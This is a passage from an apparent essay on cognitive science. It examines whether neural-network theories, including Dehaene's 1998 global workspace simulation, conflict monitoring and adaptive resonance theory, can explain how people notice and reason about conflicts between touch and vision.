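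Each error raised the network's "vigilance". (This is a different quantity from the one in adaptive resonance theory and controls how active the workspace is.) If $V$ is the current level, the change after each response is

$$\Delta V = \begin{cases} -0.1\,V & \text{after a correct response}\\ 0.5\,(1-V) & \text{after an error}\end{cases}$$

Vigilance rises quickly after errors and falls slowly after correct responses. If it starts at 0.2, one error raises it to 0.6 and a second raises it to 0.8. Ten correct responses in a row would then lower it to about 0.28.

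Errors also weakened the connections between the workspace units that were active at the time, so the network dropped patterns that failed. It went through one pattern after another for about 30 trials, then settled on one that strengthened the colour signal and suppressed the word. After that it answered correctly, but only while the workspace stayed active. With practice, the direct connections from colours to names grew stronger until the network no longer needed the workspace.

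This is a real change of mode within a network. In every simulation, the network found the rule "attend to the colour" by trial and error, after roughly 5 to 50 trials. So the third premise is false if it means that no network can switch from automatic processing to something more flexible.

But the researchers did build in the switch. They decided which units belonged to the workspace, how vigilance would rise and fall, and how reward would change the connections. They also supplied feedback after every response, whereas people who hold a misleading object usually have nobody to tell them they are wrong.

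### Conflict alone does not start the workspace

The second task in this simulation is the most relevant to touch and vision. The network received conflicting inputs throughout, but the workspace stayed inactive while the answers were correct and became active only when the network made errors. If people worked the same way, Rock and Victor's participants would have gone on seeing a rectangle indefinitely, since nothing they did produced an error. Most of them did behave this way. But the simulation can't explain the people who noticed the conflict without any feedback, or the surprise people feel when a product's material is not what it seemed.

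In the broader theory behind the simulation, Dehaene and colleagues propose that new, unpredicted or emotionally important signals also activate the workspace. They list novelty detection among the features they hoped to add. A modified simulation could raise vigilance whenever competition between units stayed high for long enough. It would then respond to unsettled conflicts but ignore those that a dominant pathway settled quickly, as vision may do in visual capture. This would connect conflict monitoring to the workspace and remove the need for outside feedback.

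The critic can fairly reply that a threshold that switches on a second process explains when the process starts, but not how it comes to be *about* the conflict. In the simulation, the workspace solves the problem by suppressing the word, which makes the disagreement between word and colour less available than before. But a person deciding whether to trust their eyes has to keep in mind that the square looks narrow and feels wide, and consider what could explain both.

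Supporters can point out that the full theory connects the workspace to speech, memory and planning, even though the simulation only names words and colours. But the difference between the two signals would still have to reach the workspace. Dehaene (2026), in lecture slides on the workspace model, says that only one coalition of processors sends its outputs to the workspace at any moment, so the seen and felt sizes would have to belong to the same coalition or be compared beforehand. Opposite units could make this comparison, but the 1998 simulation has none.

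The researchers say their simulation lacks, among other things, representations of the self that might let the simulated organism reflect on its own processes. A person uses such a representation when thinking "my eyes may be misleading me." The researchers also suggest only that intense workspace activity "might be associated with" a feeling of effort. Even if that is right, it would not explain why the activity feels like anything.

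### Three different gaps

"Leaving out the hand-off" could mean that a theory has no conflict signal, that it has no route from the signal to deliberate reasoning, or that it doesn't explain experience. The network theories differ on all three:

| Theory or model | Conflict signal | Route to deliberate reasoning | Account of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward network trained only to identify objects | None built in | None | None |
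| Network that separates one event from two | Balance of congruent and opposite units | None | None |
| Conflict monitoring | Competition between units | Partial: strengthens attention to what the task requires | None |
| Adaptive resonance theory | Mismatch with an expectation | Partial: automatically searches for another category | Claims that all conscious states are resonant |
| 1998 workspace simulation | None: responds to errors | Partial: tries new patterns of attention | Suggests a link with the feeling of effort |

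The first gap is a fair criticism of many trained networks, but not of network theories as a whole. Several networks detect that two inputs disagree, and one learned to do so in a purely feedforward way. None of the networks in the table was built to compare the seen and felt size of an object in the hand, but nothing about touch seems to rule out such a network.

The second gap is more serious, because every route in the table ends before evaluation. The networks attend more closely, try another category or change the pattern of attention. None of them represents the possibility that one sense is wrong, works out how to check which one, and then carries out the check. A network that did would close its eyes or move the lens when its two inputs disagreed, and would do so more readily when there was evidence of a lens. Researchers could test this with objects and distortions that were not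 in its training. If the network only repeated a previously rewarded check, it would have learned another automatic response.

The third gap is the widest, but it is the weakest reason for singling out neural-network theories, because Bayesian causal inference has the same gap and is not one of them. Only adaptive resonance theory makes a general claim about which states are conscious, and that claim is incomplete. The review *Theoretical Models of Consciousness* notes that the theory doesn't treat every resonant state as conscious, so something else must distinguish the conscious ones. Because a noticed conflict is one that a person can report, a network theory could explain how people notice conflicts and reason about them without answering the question of experience.
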